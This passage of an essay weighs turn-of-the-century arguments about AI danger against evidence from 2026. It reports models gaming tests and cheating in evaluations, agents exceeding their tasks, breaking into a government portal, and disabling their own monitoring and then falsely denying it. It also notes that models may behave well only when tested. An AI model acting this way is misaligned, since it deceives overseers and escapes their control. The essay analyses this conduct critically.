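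Moravec expected robots to compete with people. Joy quotes him comparing people to South America's marsupials, most of which died out within a few thousand years of meeting slightly more efficient mammals from the north. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live, though governments might tax the robots and support people for a long time.

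Russell's argument is a more general answer to Nielsen, because a machine could acquire power to complete a task without any ambition to rule. Nielsen's example is also less reassuring than it seems, since people kill bacteria whenever they wash their hands, without wanting to dominate them. Still, Nielsen claimed only that domination was far from certain, and no evidence from 2026 contradicts that.

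More argued that a superintelligence would need access to money and cooperation. He offered this as a reason to expect gradual change, not as a guarantee of safety, but it also bears on danger because people could refuse to help the machine.

So far people have seldom refused to cooperate with AI. Companies give agents access to their code and internal systems because this makes the agents more useful. METR considered this risky enough to run a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concerns "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without the company's knowledge or permission. More was right that AI would depend on other people's cooperation, but this dependence protects people only if they notice when they should stop cooperating.

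### Searle's argument against Bostrom

The objection from consciousness had nothing to do with danger in 1999, when Searle granted Kurzweil's forecasts about what computers would do. Searle applied it to danger fifteen years later, in a review of *Superintelligence* (2014), in which Bostrom had warned that a superintelligent machine might pursue goals incompatible with human survival.

Searle replied that computers have, "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*). He accepted that consciousness doesn't matter if the aim is to fly a plane or win at chess. But he argued that a malicious superintelligence would be a threat only if its malice were real, which would require consciousness. He could easily imagine a person programming robots to kill everyone in sight, and denied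 only that computers could set out to do so themselves.

Hibbard, a computer scientist, thought Searle was wrong about this because the danger lies in what machines do. Google had taken great care over the safety of its self-driving cars, though nobody thought the cars meant any harm. Hibbard also described failures that involve no malice. For example, a machine designed to get people's approval might change the people themselves if that were easier than earning it.

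MIRI made a similar reply, quoting Russell's remark that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". Bostrom defined superintelligence without taking a position on whether it would be conscious, so an argument that computers lack consciousness did not contradict him.

Searle's favourite example also counts against his conclusion. By his account, Deep Blue did not know it was playing chess and could not have wanted to win, but it still beat Kasparov. If a machine can beat a person at chess without wanting to, it can presumably beat people at other things in the same way.

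Searle dismissed Bostrom's warning by arguing that superintelligent computers would not destroy people by themselves, because machines have no real motives. His conclusion is a forecast, and it remains open because no such computers exist. His claim about motives is not a forecast, and it does not support the conclusion, because machines could cause harm without intending to. A defender could fairly say that such harm is an accident, like a bridge collapse, and that Searle never denied the possibility of accidents. But engineers take bridge collapses seriously, so calling the harm an accident does not justify dismissing the warning.

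### Unintended aims

Bostrom had been much less worried in 1998. In his comment on Vinge, he wrote that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made "a serious mistake". He thought a superintelligence could want only to turn the universe into park benches, but he could hardly imagine why anyone would build one. For him, the important question was therefore which values its creators would choose.

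This sounds reasonable if people write a machine's goals into its program, but developers don't write a language model's goals. They reward the behaviour they want, and the model may learn something else that earns the same reward. If a developer rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, the model may learn to tamper with the tests instead of writing good code. Neither the believers nor the critics of 2000 said much about this kind of failure.

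This behaviour is now common. The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests models by having them break into practice computer systems to find a hidden piece of text. It counts an action as cheating if the model uses a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. Every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. CyberScoop reported that some searched the internet for solutions or attacked unrelated systems. When a user challenged the models, they agreed less than half the time that breaking the rules was wrong.

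The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, covering 25 scenarios in which agents might cheat. The two tests set different tasks, so the rates can be compared within each test but not between them.

| Test | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Claude 4.7 Opus | 9.1% |
| AI Security Institute | GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| AI Security Institute | GPT-5.6-Sol | 12.6% |
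| AI Security Institute | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Gray Swan | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gray Swan | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The institute's researchers found that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and they attributed the behaviour to training methods, according to CyberScoop. The wide differences in Gray Swan's results suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. Still, if GPT-6.2 Astra cheated as often in everyday work as in the test, a million tasks would produce about 8,000 cases, though everyday work probably offers fewer opportunities to cheat than a test designed to find cheating.

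Similar behaviour happens outside tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent knowingly exceeded its task and tried to hide something. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. In one, an agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Brown and Duguid foresaw this difficulty in 2001, writing that society would need to know who was responsible if autonomous software caused an accident.

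ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that two OpenAI agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

These incidents show that models can pursue aims their developers didn't intend, even when no one has made an unusual blunder, though they don't show that any model wants to harm people. Bostrom's remark was about superintelligence, so his conclusion is still open, but the assumption behind it has proved false for existing models. He later changed his emphasis, making unintended goals central to his 2014 book.

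### Why the risk was still low

If AI agents already have some conflicting aims and plenty of access, their limited capability matters a great deal. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that their developers did not intend. The company addressed all three conditions for danger, claiming that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm.

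METR published its assessment of this case, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

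Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed their review but didn't, and it removed nothing. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Brown and Duguid's social brakes were therefore working to some extent, but they depended on the permission of the company they were meant to restrain.

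Lanier deserves some credit. He thought people would be safe because machines would not be competent enough to threaten them, and in 2026 limited competence was still the main protection. But he expected that protection to last as long as software stayed bad, and capability no longer depends on software quality. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". After that, by METR's estimate, the models improved about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

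METR reached a similar conclusion about automated AI research in November, agreeing that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. This is weak evidence about later models. Anthropic lists several ways its assessment could be wrong. For example, relevant abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and models might recognise tests more often than the company believes, which could allow them to behave well only when tested.

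### The dangers Lanier preferred to stress

Lanier feared that technology would divide people rather than annihilate them, a contrast with Joy that Cave (2001) drew in *Artificial Stupidity*. In his essay, Lanier argued that computers let people make fortunes in months instead of decades, so those who were good at getting rich would have time to get much richer. He worried less about the poor than about the gap between the "ultra-rich and the merely better off". He wondered whether the two groups would still be recognisable as one species by mid-century if the rich could also buy longer lives and genetically improved children.

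Lanier's prediction of a widening gap at the top has come true. In 2000, Forbes estimated the wealth of Bill Gates, then the richest person in the world, at about $60 billion. In October 2025, it estimated Elon Musk's at $500 billion, more than four times as much after inflation. Most of the largest fortunes now belong to founders of technology companies, which fits his explanation, although rising share prices and tax policy have also contributed to their growth.

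The biological part is still open. Nobody can buy near-immortality, but the rich do live longer. Their advantage grew in the United States between 2001 and 2014, though software and genetic engineering had little to do with that. The economist Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2016 that life expectancy rose over that period by 2.3 years for men in the top 5% of incomes and by only 0.3 years for men in the bottom 5%.

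Lanier also worried that people would lower their standards to suit software. He told Cave that Microsoft Word kept capitalising the "i" when he typed "tele-i", his abbreviation for "tele-immersion". He blamed programmers who cared more about making computers seem autonomous than about helping users. He wanted computer scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath.

This has failed as a general account of artificial intelligence, but its warning about people has been borne out. His example was Americans borrowing money just to get better scores from credit-rating programs. Lenders now sell "credit-builder loans" mainly for that purpose, and the borrower usually makes all the payments before receiving the money. People also trust AI when they should check it. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

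Lanier now works at Microsoft, and his main view has changed little. In 2023 he told The Guardian that he was less afraid of AI destroying people than of people using it to drive themselves insane, until they no longer understood one another well enough to survive. In *There Is No A.I.*, an essay for The New Yorker that year, he urged readers to think of AI as a tool, not a creature. He described a language model as a collaboration among the people whose work it learned from, and proposed that developers trace its answers back to those people so that they could be credited or paid.
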